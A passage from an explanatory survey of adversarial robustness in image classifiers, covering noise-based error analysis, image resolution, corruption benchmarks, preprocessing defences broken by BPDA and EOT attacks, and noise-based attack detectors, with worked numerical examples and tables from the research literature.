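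Suppose that the decision boundary near a picture is flat, as it is for a linear classifier, and that it lies at distance d. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, because sideways movement never crosses it. That part is a single random number from a bell curve of width σ, however many pixels the picture has. The label changes when this number is larger than d. If μ is the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong, then

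μ = Φ(−d/σ), so d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t.

Ford and colleagues work through an example with an error rate of 1 percent at σ = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is at distance 0.23. A change of that length, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, is about one brightness step per value. Each of the n values adds about σ² to a noisy copy's squared distance from the picture, so the typical distance is σ√n, or 5.54, which is 24 times the distance to the nearest error. With three values per picture, the typical distance would be 0.17, and the typical noisy copy would be closer than the nearest error.

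The formula can also be run backwards to find the error rate for a given distance. The table again uses σ = 0.1.

| Distance to the nearest error | Share of noisy copies with the wrong label | Copies needed to expect one error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 0.31 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.50 | 3 in 10 million | 3.5 million |
| 1.00 | 8 in 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²³ |

In the last case, a computer that tested a billion copies per second would take about four million years, on average, to find one error. But an error at distance 1 may be within an attacker's reach, since the usual budget of 8/255 per value allows a total length of up to 1.74. A classifier could therefore pass every feasible test at this noise level and still be vulnerable to attack.

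A tester could use stronger noise instead. At σ = 0.43, a distance of 1 again corresponds to an error rate of 1 percent. But the typical noisy copy is about 24 from the photograph, and the calculation assumes that the boundary stays flat over that whole range.

### How closely real networks follow the formula

The boundary of a neural network is not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They had trained some in the ordinary way and others on noisy pictures, and they also used a CIFAR-10 network trained on attacked pictures. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network got 1 percent of the noisy copies wrong, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most pictures were close to the line the formula predicts.

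One example is an ImageNet photograph of a panda. With noise at σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1 percent of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula puts the nearest error of this kind at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189, while a typical noisy copy was about 31 from the original. When the attack could aim for any wrong label, it found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance the formula gave for the poodle errors. The network labelled that image an indri, a kind of lemur.

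The network trained on attacks fit the formula least well. Its nearest errors were farther away than its performance in noise predicted, so its training had given it some protection that the noise test did not detect.

Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which does not require a flat boundary. If a share μ of the noisy copies are errors, with μ below one half, then at least half of all the noisy copies are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary is the best possible case. A classifier with a 1 percent error rate at σ = 0.1 has an error within 0.23 of at least half of the noisy copies, whatever its design.

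This theorem is about the noisy copies, which are typically 5.54 away from the clean photograph. A classifier could make no mistakes within a distance of 3 from the photograph and still get 1 percent of the noisy copies wrong. Another could have a thin spike of errors that reaches almost to the photograph but is too narrow for noise to hit. The link between the two kinds of error near a clean photograph therefore depends on the boundary being roughly flat, which researchers have to measure for each network.

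### Why random changes miss nearby errors

A linear classifier also shows why random changes are so much less effective than chosen ones. If a picture is at distance d from the boundary, an attacker can move it straight there with a change of length d. In n dimensions, only about 1/√n of a random change's length points towards the boundary, so the change has to be about √n times as long to have the same effect. This factor is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 388 for an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values.

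*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives an example with 2,500 dimensions. With the chance of an error fixed at 1 percent, the classifier could withstand random changes at least 15 times as large as the smallest adversarial change. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) proves the same √n scaling for several kinds of noise if the linear classifier's weights are random.

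An attacker can benefit from this gap without full control of the picture. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) considers an attacker who can change the picture only within m randomly chosen directions out of n, but can search freely among them. The smallest change that causes an error is then about √(n/m) times as long as it would be with full control. With 1 percent of the directions, it is about ten times as long, which may still be too small to see.

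Sutton and colleagues calculate how rarely random testing would reveal a nearby error. If a flat boundary is at distance ε and the tester draws changes evenly from a ball of radius δ, the chance that any one of them crosses the boundary is at most

½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

If a random change to a CIFAR-10 picture is drawn from a ball ten times as wide as the smallest attack, the chance that it reveals the weakness is about one in ten million. Even 2,000 such changes per picture would reveal the weakness in at most one picture in 5,000.

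Their trained networks failed more often than that. For classifiers of two CIFAR-10 classes, 2,000 random changes from a ball of this size fooled the network at least once on about 41 percent of the test pictures that were open to attack. With a ball five times as wide as the attack, the share was 2.6 percent. The boundaries may have been curved, or the attacks may not have found the nearest errors.

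The discrepancy is smaller when expressed as a distance. On a flat boundary, an error rate of 1 in 2,000 corresponds to noise about 17 times as long as the smallest attack, and here ten times was often enough. Because the tail of a bell curve falls steeply, a moderate error in the distance produces an enormous error in the probability. A noise test can therefore estimate the distance fairly well, even though the distance predicts the error rate poorly.

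Sutton and colleagues also describe a case where random testing works well. If the typical distance between the data and the boundary shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows, random changes keep causing errors at a steady rate. Designers want a gap between their data and the boundary, but this gap also makes the remaining weakness hard to detect with random tests.

Training on noise has a similar limitation. In the experiments by Sutton and colleagues, it lowered accuracy a lot and did little to reduce the share of pictures open to attack. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, point out that nearly all Gaussian noise of strength σ lies in a thin shell at distance σ√n from the picture. Lowering the average loss on this shell does not guarantee a low loss inside it. When they trained a network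 only on pictures with noise at σ = 0.05, its loss was lowest at almost exactly that noise level and higher for weaker noise or none. Mixing clean pictures into the training largely solved this problem.

### Whether higher resolution helps

Turnbull and Čevora draw a more hopeful conclusion from the geometry of many dimensions, and they base their advice to raise image resolution on it. In k dimensions, the volume of a ball of radius ε is

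π^(k/2) ε^k / Γ(k/2 + 1),

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. As k grows, the denominator eventually outgrows the rest, and the volume tends to zero. The roughly k² shifted, mirrored and rotated copies of the ball are too few to make up for the shrinkage. They conclude that a random picture becomes less and less likely to fall in an unstable region as resolution rises.

This calculation covers the copies of one ball, but a boundary has infinitely many points, and the region near it need not shrink. Turnbull and Čevora recognise that they must add up the balls along the whole boundary. They argue that the result still holds because the cube of all possible pictures has a volume of 1, but this only shows that the total is at most 1.

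Suppose a classifier calls a picture bright if its average pixel value is above one half, and dark otherwise. If pixel values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, half of all pictures lie within a Euclidean distance of about 0.19 of the boundary at any high resolution. Moving that far means changing each value by nearly one brightness step (1/255) in a CIFAR-10 picture, but by only about an eighth of a step in an ImageNet picture.

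In many high-dimensional spaces, almost all points are close to any set that fills at least half the space. This effect is called concentration of measure. Bastounis and colleagues give a short proof for a sphere of radius 1. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so the square of its height above or below the equator averages 1/n. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can be far above its average, the chance that the height is n^(−1/4) or more is at most 1/√n. At least 98 percent of the points are therefore within 0.134 of the equator in 3,072 dimensions, and at least 99.7 percent are within 0.051 in 150,528 dimensions.

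Therefore, if everything north of the equator belongs to one class and everything south of it to another, nearly all points lie close to a perfect classifier's boundary. This does not guarantee adversarial examples in the usual sense, because a point that crosses the equator also changes its true class. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, note that some theorems require only a change in the prediction, while others require the attacker to reach a picture that the classifier gets wrong. An attacker cannot do the latter against a perfect classifier, because it gets no pictures wrong.

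They examine a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues that comes close to saying that adversarial examples are inevitable. It applies to any classifier that assigns less than half of the cube to a given class. A picture from this class is either already misclassified or has a differently labelled picture within L2 distance ε, with probability at least

1 − U e^(−πε²) / (2πε),

where U is the highest density of the class anywhere in the cube. If the class is spread evenly over the cube, U is 1, and the probability is above 99 percent for a distance of 1.

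Photographs are not spread out like this. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of a box around all the pictures in a class and wrote it as e^(−λn). For photographs of vegetable seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96. This makes U so large that for attacks of realistic size the formula gives a probability below zero, which is uninformative. The volume estimates are rough, because the researchers had only 300 original pictures per class and made the rest by rotating, cropping and filtering them. But unless the estimates are far too low, the theorem does not show that attacks on photographs are inevitable.

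*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) proves a result for any classifier of digital images by matching each possible image to a small cell of the cube. Nearly all of these images look like static, so the proof does not establish the result for photographs either.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore tested the effect of resolution directly. They prepared the same pictures at four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels wide, and trained 192 networks, each on one size. Some had defences, including adversarial training. The researchers then looked for the smallest change that fooled each network on 90 percent of the pictures it had classified correctly, and compared the most robust network at each size.

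For photographs of food, the change needed to cause an error fell from about 4.5 brightness steps per value at the smallest image size to 1.9 at the largest. For the harder task of identifying which AI system had generated a picture, it fell from 2.2 steps to less than half a step. The total distance to the nearest error increased, from 2.0 to 5.2 for food, because the largest images had 39 times as many values to change. Whether a person can see the change depends more on its size per value than on the total distance.

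This is evidence against raising resolution as a defence, though higher-resolution images also gave higher clean accuracy. *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (2018) had earlier argued that attacks become easier as resolution rises. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of neural networks.

### Corruption benchmarks and attacks

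If natural and adversarial errors are one phenomenon, networks that cope well with degraded pictures should also resist attacks. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created ImageNet-C, the standard test for degraded pictures, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 corruptions, such as noise, motion blur, snow and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. To make the corruptions comparable, they divide a network's total error on each one by AlexNet's, then average the 15 results.

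They also found that adversarial logit pairing, a training method meant to stop attacks, made networks considerably more stable under ordinary changes to a picture, even though attackers had already found a way around it.

In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) tested the connection in both directions. They trained ResNet-18 networks to recognise five kinds of animal, using either ten common changes or PGD attacks. The table shows accuracy after each change, divided by clean accuracy.

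| Training | White-box PGD | Noise | Blur | Lower contrast | Shift | Average of all ten common changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| With the ten common changes | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| With PGD attacks | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Training on common changes gave almost no protection against PGD, and training on PGD did not change average robustness to common changes. Laugros and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are independent. But the average stayed the same only because losses on contrast and shifts cancelled out large gains on noise and blur. Ford and colleagues would predict the gain on noise. They found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where a network trained on attacks was 55 percent accurate under the most severe loss of contrast, compared with 85 percent for an ordinary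 network.

The result also depends on how strong the attacks are during training. Kireev and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on the same 15 kinds of corruption. An ordinary network was about 74.5 percent accurate. Training on attacks of up to 1/255 raised this to 82.7 percent, but training on the usual 8/255 lowered it to 73.8 percent because the network lost too much accuracy on clean pictures. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, even the best setting improved accuracy on corrupted pictures by less than one percentage point.

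Larger and more recent comparisons find little connection. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) measured 326 ImageNet networks and found no statistically significant correlation between adversarial and corruption robustness, each taken relative to clean accuracy. In 11 pairs of networks, adversarial training raised the adversarial score from 0.12 to 0.52. The corruption score fell from 0.66 to 0.62, a difference that could be due to chance. These networks differ in many ways, which could hide a real effect of noise errors.

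*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) varied only the width of a bottleneck in a vision transformer. As the bottleneck narrowed, accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images fell from 77.2 to 50.2 percent, and clean accuracy also fell. Adversarial robustness was low at every width.

Performance on corrupted pictures can itself be fragile. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on noisy pictures and tested it on the benchmark's strongest Gaussian noise. It was 57 percent accurate when they added the noise directly, but only 10 percent accurate on the benchmark's published files, which have the same kind of noise plus light JPEG compression that people can hardly see.

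### What a noise test can reveal

The connection with noise is still useful for checking claims about a defence. If a defence has moved the boundary away from ordinary pictures, and the boundary is roughly flat, the network should also make fewer errors in noise. If the defence only masks the gradients, PGD will fail to find errors that are still there, and performance in noise will not improve. Ford and colleagues tested several ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression, several ways of removing noise, and random resizing. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. The test needs no gradients and no attack designed for the defence, so the designers could have run it before publishing.

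Such a check might help with one result in the survey by Hesse and colleagues. A1, a training recipe that lasts longer than usual and does not include attacks, raised the adversarial score from 0.12 to 0.47 but lowered the corruption score from 0.50 to 0.06. They suggest that the longer training moved the boundary away from the data. But a more distant boundary should also have helped with noise, so gradient masking is another possibility. Their adversarial score uses only PGD and the fast gradient sign method, although they report that AutoAttack led to very similar conclusions overall.

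Passing a random-noise test is weak evidence that a defence works. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) notes that training on random changes improves performance under those changes but leaves worst-case robustness near zero. However, the same bell-curve formula supports a guarantee in randomized smoothing, a defence that labels a picture by a vote over predictions on many noisy copies of it.

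Failing the test is stronger evidence against a defence, but Ford and colleagues found an exception in a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on attacked MNIST digits. The network withstood small attacks better than an ordinary network but did no better in noise, because its decision boundary was far from flat.

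## Cleaning the image before classifying it

People still recognise a dog after someone has cropped, compressed or slightly blurred the photograph. An attacker's changes are often more fragile. For example, moving an attacked picture by three pixels restored the correct answer in LLaVA-1.5. This suggests a simple defence: process every picture before classifying it, in the hope of removing the attack while keeping the object recognisable. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested five such transformations on ImageNet in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*.

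Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of eight levels. JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice. Cropping takes 30 random squares from the picture, enlarges them and averages the classifier's predictions for them.

Total variation minimisation and image quilting go further and rebuild the picture. Total variation minimisation drops about half the pixels at random and looks for a picture that fits the rest while keeping the differences between neighbouring pixels small. Image quilting replaces each piece of the picture with a patch chosen at random from the ten most similar in a library of a million small patches of clean photographs. Every pixel in the result therefore comes from a photograph that the attacker never altered, though the attacker can still influence which patches are chosen.

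### The reported accuracies and the assumed attacker

The transformations worked best when Guo and colleagues also trained the network on transformed pictures. The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy when they trained it this way and then attacked the retrained network. The attack's average change to a picture had a Euclidean length 6 percent of the picture's own.

| Attack | Cropping | Total variation minimisation | Quilting |
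|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.41% | 66.29% | 69.66% |
| Fast gradient sign method, one step | 49.52% | 31.37% | 39.55% |
| Fast gradient sign method, ten steps | 43.89% | 40.99% | 33.22% |
| Carlini–Wagner, which searches for a small L2 change | 41.06% | 48.41% | 30.51% |

A rival defence that trained on attacked pictures scored only 5.07 percent against the ten-step attack. In an easier test, the attacker prepared the pictures on an ordinary ResNet-50, and the defender used a different network and combined three of the transformations. The defender's accuracy was about 71 percent, compared with 75 percent on clean pictures.

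In all these tests, the attacker did not know that the defender would transform the picture. Guo and colleagues call the setting in the table "gray-box" because the attacker has the network's parameters but is unaware of the defence. They expected total variation minimisation and quilting to resist even an attacker who knew about them, because neither has a usable gradient and both make random choices that the attacker cannot predict. They criticised other defences for violating Kerckhoffs' principle, but left attacks designed for their own transformations to future work.

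Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published such attacks about three months later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

### Three ways to spoil a gradient

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that the design of a defence makes unavoidable, and they distinguish three kinds.

A gradient is shattered when it does not exist or is wrong, often because the defence includes an abrupt operation such as rounding. Gradients are stochastic when the defence makes random choices, so the right direction for one choice may be wrong for the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs many computations in a row. The gradient of such a chain is the product of the slopes of its steps, so fifty slopes of ½ give a gradient below 10⁻¹⁵, and fifty slopes of 2 give one of about 10¹⁵.

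The problem has several symptoms. A one-step attack may do better than one with many steps, or an attack without gradients may do better than one that uses them. Random search may find errors that PGD misses. Accuracy may also stay high when the attacker can change the picture without limit, which should be impossible because such an attacker could replace the pig with an airliner.

### Attacking through a rounding step

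Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to attack defences with shattered gradients. The forward pass runs a picture through the system to get a score. The backward pass works back from the score to the pixels to find the gradient. BPDA uses the real defence on the forward pass and a smooth substitute on the backward pass.

Take a picture with one pixel, whose value is 0.52. The defence rounds it to the nearest tenth, z, and the classifier computes the score

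m = 0.30 − z²,

with "cat" for a positive score and "dog" for a negative one. The attacker may change the pixel by at most 0.05 and takes steps of 0.02. A tiny change to the pixel leaves z at 0.5, so the true slope is zero and ordinary PGD cannot start. BPDA proceeds as follows.

1. Run the real system. It rounds 0.52 to 0.5, and the score is 0.05.
2. Find the slope of the classifier alone at the rounded value. It is −2z, or −1.0.
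3. Treat rounding as if it left every value unchanged, so that its slope is 1 instead of 0. The estimated slope for the original pixel is then also −1.0.
4. Brighten the pixel by one step, because this should lower the score, and repeat.

| Step | Pixel | Rounded value | Score | True slope | Slope used | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 | 0.5 | +0.05 | 0 | −1.0 | cat |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.5 | +0.05 | 0 | −1.0 | cat |
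| 2 | 0.56 | 0.6 | −0.06 | 0 | −1.2 | dog |

The first step has no visible effect, but the attacker keeps going in the same direction and crosses the rounding threshold on the second.

The substitution works because rounding preserves the average change. If eight levels are evenly spaced from black to white, neighbouring levels are about 36 brightness steps apart. If the pixel values are also evenly spread, brightening a pixel by 8 steps has about a 22 percent chance of moving it to the next level, a change of 36 steps, so the average change after rounding is still 8. Rounding erases most of the individual changes but not their combined effect on a classifier that adds up many pixels.

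This shortcut suits any cleaning step whose output looks much like its input. For other steps, the attacker needs a different substitute. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns a pixel value of 0.66 into the string 1111110000, and Athalye and colleagues replaced its abrupt jumps with ramps. They found that the attack needed the real defence on the forward pass, because using the substitute on both the forward and backward passes made the attack many times weaker or made it fail.

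### Attacking through random choices

For random defences, they used expectation over transformation, or EOT, which Athalye had developed earlier with other colleagues. The attacker averages the gradient over many random choices and looks for one change that works for most of them. In symbols, if t is a random transformation and f the classifier, the attacker uses

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))],

where E stands for the average over t.

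Suppose a defence picks crop A or crop B at random, with equal probability. The attacker can change two pixels by amounts a and b, each between −0.10 and 0.10. The cat score is 0.05 − a + 0.3b in crop A and 0.05 + 0.3a − b in crop B.

| Attack | a | b | Score in crop A | Score in crop B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Uses the gradient for crop A | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.08 | +0.18 |
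| Uses the average gradient | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

The attack on crop A makes the classifier more certain of "cat" in crop B. The slope averaged over the two crops is −0.35 for each pixel, so an attacker who uses EOT brightens both pixels and gets "dog" for either crop.

Real defences have too many possible random choices for an attacker to try them all, but a sample is enough. Ten samples per step gave useful gradients against a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network. Another defence randomly resized and padded each picture. Its designers reported 32.8 percent accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed an attack over many more random choices as "computationally impossible". EOT reduced the accuracy to zero, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten tries.

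### The nine defences of 2018

Athalye and colleagues defeated each of Guo's transformations separately, using BPDA for bit-depth reduction and JPEG, EOT for cropping, and both for total variation minimisation and quilting. Guo's strongest defences had been more than 60 percent accurate when the perturbation's norm was 1 percent of the image's. The new attack reduced this accuracy to 0 percent and produced the attacker's chosen wrong label every time.

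Guo's defence was one of nine that they examined from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They chose the papers that argued for robustness against white-box attackers without proving it. They included Guo's paper even though its experiments had never given the attacker access to the transformation.

| Defence | Pictures | Obfuscated gradients | Accuracy under the new attack |
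|---|---|---|---|
| Guo's transformations | ImageNet | Shattered and stochastic | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 0% |
| Detection by local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 5% |
| Randomly switching off parts of the network | CIFAR-10 | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
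| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None | 15% |

Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues count six of these as completely beaten and Defense-GAN as partly beaten. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both clean the image with generative models, which have learned what typical pictures look like. The attacks did not push the accuracy of the other two defenses, both forms of adversarial training, below what their designers had claimed. For cascade adversarial training, that claim was only 16 percent, with the attacker limited to half the usual change to the image.

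Adding a preprocessing step could even weaken a defense. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a claimed accuracy of 80 percent on CIFAR-10, but a stronger attack reduced it to 30 percent, well below adversarial training alone. The training had used a weak attack that could not get past the encoding, so the network never learned to resist a strong one.

### Keeping the transformation secret

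Defenders can reply that a real attacker may not know how they clean the image. After corresponding with Guo's team, Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that quilting may be stronger against an attacker who lacks the exact details. *Blind Pre-Processing* (2018) proposes a defence that relies on keeping such details secret. It hides the preprocessing layer and protects it with a key, but leaves the rest of the system open to the attacker.

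In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) put JPEG compression in front of a ResNet-50 and allowed changes of up to 4/255. Accuracy was 70.30 percent without an attack, 65.68 percent when the attacker had the classifier but did not know about the compression, and 5.19 percent when the attacker knew about both. Nearly all the protection depended on the attacker not knowing about the compression, which any attacker might guess.

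Kerckhoffs' principle allows a defence to rely on a secret key, but a transformation may be too hard to replace to serve as one, because Guo's best results required retraining the network to match it. Making new random choices for each picture does not help much either, since an attacker using EOT needs to know only the possible choices, not the next one. It also gives a persistent attacker more chances. A picture that fools the classifier on 10 percent of draws has an 88 percent chance of fooling it at least once in 20 submissions. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) compared three randomised defences with versions that made no random choices and found them about equally robust under PGD. Tramèr and colleagues likewise concluded that adding randomness rarely helps unless the defence has a principled reason for it.

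A secret can still make attacks harder. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found that JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction helped only slightly overall, but sometimes much more against attackers who could see only the classifier's outputs. Outside computer vision, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked the network that identifies file types for Gmail in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. They could fool it 90 percent of the time by changing 13 bytes. After they added a defence that relies on a small set of secrets, even a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20 percent of the time.

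Carlini co-wrote both this paper and the 2018 one, which argued that a defence is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. The two positions are compatible because the 2018 paper tested claims that a classifier resists a fully informed attacker, while Nasr and colleagues wanted to ensure that the classifier was no longer the easiest part of a larger system to attack. *Shield* (2018), which proposes a JPEG defence, also recommends it only as one layer among several.

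Keeping the classifier secret does not guarantee such a benefit. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) built attacks on public models and used them to mislead commercial systems whose internals they did not know. They altered the picture in various ways while searching for an attack, much as EOT does, and a screenshot of an attacked picture still misled image search engines.

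### How designers test a cleaning step now

BPDA and EOT have become routine tests. *TARO* (2026) uses 50 BPDA steps and averages 15 random samples to estimate the gradients. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports separate results for an attacker who does not have the cleaning step and for one who knows even its random seed.

Räber and colleagues' tests of Hyperprior, a neural network that compresses images, show why a single attack with exact gradients is not enough to evaluate a defense. At a budget of 4/255, PGD through the compressor had no effect, leaving accuracy at about 79 percent. An attack that ignored the compressor did better, reducing accuracy to 48.76 percent, and this difference is one of the symptoms of masked gradients. In a longer test, replacing the compressor's gradients with random numbers worked about as well as using the real ones. The researchers then trained a second network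 to imitate the compressor and used it for the backward pass, which reduced accuracy to 0.98 percent.

CRDR, a compressor that fills in realistic detail, did better, keeping 34.50 percent accuracy under the strongest ten-step attack. With 400 steps, accuracy fell to 19.22 percent, but most of the drop came in the first 100. Räber and colleagues attribute the remaining robustness to the realistic detail. But CRDR lowered accuracy when they put it in front of networks that already had strong defences.

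Designers now also write attacks against their own defences. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) wanted to protect person detectors, networks that draw a box around each person in a picture. An attacker can hide from these detectors by holding up a printed patch or wearing patterned clothes. The pattern may be plainly visible, but it covers only part of the scene.

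The researchers used a wavelet transform to compare these patterns with patches of ordinary photographs, measuring contrast between neighbouring areas at several scales. The attack patterns had much stronger contrasts at most scales. The defence therefore blurs every region whose contrast exceeds a threshold and passes the result to the detector. The researchers tested it against three adaptive attacks, giving the attacker full knowledge of the blurring step. The table shows average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when the detector misses people or raises false alarms.

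| Attacker with a printed patch | Blurring, ordinary detector | Blurring, adversarially trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Does not know the defence | 83.75 | 93.21 |
| Uses gradients through the blurring and the detector | 71.68 | 90.04 |
| Also penalises strong contrasts in the pattern | 71.85 | 88.00 |
| Limits the pattern's range of brightness to the threshold | 58.78 | 92.71 |

Without blurring, the ordinary detector scored 36.99 and the adversarially trained one 55.46. On the ordinary detector, an attacker who knew the threshold could remove more than half of the apparent gain from blurring by designing a pattern that the defence would not blur. Against two kinds of patterned clothing, blurring alone scored 15.86 and 4.71. Blurring combined with adversarial training scored 70.08 and 54.64, both higher than adversarial training alone.

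Zhang, Chang and colleagues argue that the combination works because an attacker who avoids strong contrasts can make only small changes to the pixels, which adversarial training is designed to resist. But they prove only the converse, that small changes to the pixels produce weak contrasts. A plain grey patch, for example, has no contrast inside it but can greatly change the pixels of the shirt it covers. The evidence for the combined defence is therefore its performance against the attacks they tried, and a different low-contrast pattern could still be more effective than those attacks.

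## Detecting attacks by how natural images respond to noise

Detecting an attack seems easier than cleaning a picture to recover the right label, because a detector only has to flag a tampered picture and leave it unlabeled. Some detectors add random noise, which rarely changes the label of a natural photograph but can disrupt an attacker's fragile changes.

A detector's detection rate is the share of attacked pictures it rejects, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean pictures it rejects. A detector that rejects everything has a perfect detection rate, so the detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

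### Ten detectors and the attacks behind them

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors from seven papers. Each detector relied on a supposed difference between natural and attacked images.

| What the detector uses | Number | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| A neural network trained to recognise attacked pictures | 3 | The attacker could fool the classifier and the detector together |
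| Principal component analysis, which rewrites data as a sum of patterns, ordered by how much they vary | 3 | The attacker could use only the leading patterns, or the detector raised too many false alarms |
| A statistical comparison with natural pictures | 2 | The difference was missing on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring the picture, or switching off random parts of the network | 2 | The attacker could include the blur or the random choices in the search |

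Several of the differences turned out to be specific to particular attacks. One detection network, which reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99 percent of the pictures made with two weak attacks, one of them the fast gradient sign method. Carlini and Wagner then tested this kind of detector against their own stronger attack, without trying to avoid detection. The best detector they could train caught 81 percent of the attacked pictures and raised false alarms on 28 percent of clean ones. Another detector applied principal component analysis to the inner layers, and its first stage had caught 80 percent of attacked pictures with no false alarms. Against the stronger attack on MNIST digits, that stage caught 62 percent, with a false alarm rate of 37 percent.

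A third detector was based on the assumption that an attacked picture's internal features would lie in a sparse region, far from those of the training pictures. But on CIFAR-10, 80 percent of attacked pictures lay in a denser region than their originals.

Attacked MNIST digits have more weight on the last principal components than natural digits do, but this difference comes from the dataset. These components describe the border pixels, which are almost always exactly black in MNIST, and ordinary attacks brighten them slightly. An attacker could avoid this by leaving the border unchanged, and on CIFAR-10 there was no detectable difference.

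The most effective of the ten detectors classified each picture 30 times, switching off different random parts of the network each time, and rejected the picture if the predictions varied too much. It caught 95 percent of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures when the attacker did not know about it. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack treated "rejected" as an extra class to avoid, but the detector still caught 60 percent. They traced the failure to an objective whose values varied too widely for the search to work well. Their second attack searched for a change that worked on many randomly reduced networks at once, and succeeded 98 percent of the time. The change had to be about five times as large as on an undefended network, but was still invisible on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only detector they had not completely broken, and thought randomness was the most promising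 direction for further work.

### How the scores drift

In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) made the noise test more sensitive by looking at the classifier's scores, which can change noticeably even when the label stays the same. They argued that an attacker's change is fitted so closely to one picture that random noise partly undoes it. The score of the true class should then recover, though usually not enough to restore the correct label.

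Let z_i(x) be the score of class i for picture x, and let y be the label the classifier gives. For every other class i, the detector calculates the average drift

D_i = E[z_i(x + η) − z_y(x + η)] − [z_i(x) − z_y(x)],

where η is random noise and E is the average over many samples of it. The drift is positive if noise brings class i closer to the predicted class. Because some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, the detector adjusts each drift by its usual mean and spread for that pair. It rejects the picture if any adjusted drift is above a threshold.

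The scores below are invented and leave out that adjustment. Suppose the detector rejects any picture with a drift above 2. The classifier labels all three pictures "dog", with or without noise.

| Picture | Cat and dog scores | Average scores with noise | Drift towards "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | 3 and 8 | 3.3 and 7.6 | 0.7 |
| Cat attacked with PGD | 4 and 14 | 7 and 10 | 7.0 |
| Cat given an ordinary dog's scores | 3 and 8 | 4 and 7.5 | 1.5 |

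On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the detector caught 99.1 percent of PGD attacks on a wide ResNet and raised false alarms on 0.2 percent of clean pictures. Roth and colleagues also tried an attacker who knew about the noise and ran PGD on the average loss over 100 noisy copies, much as in EOT. The detector still caught 71.4 percent of these attacks, with a false alarm rate of 4.5 percent.

Tramèr and colleagues found the weakness by splitting the drift into two parts:

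s₁ = E[z_i(x + η) − z_y(x + η)] and s₂ = z_y(x) − z_i(x).

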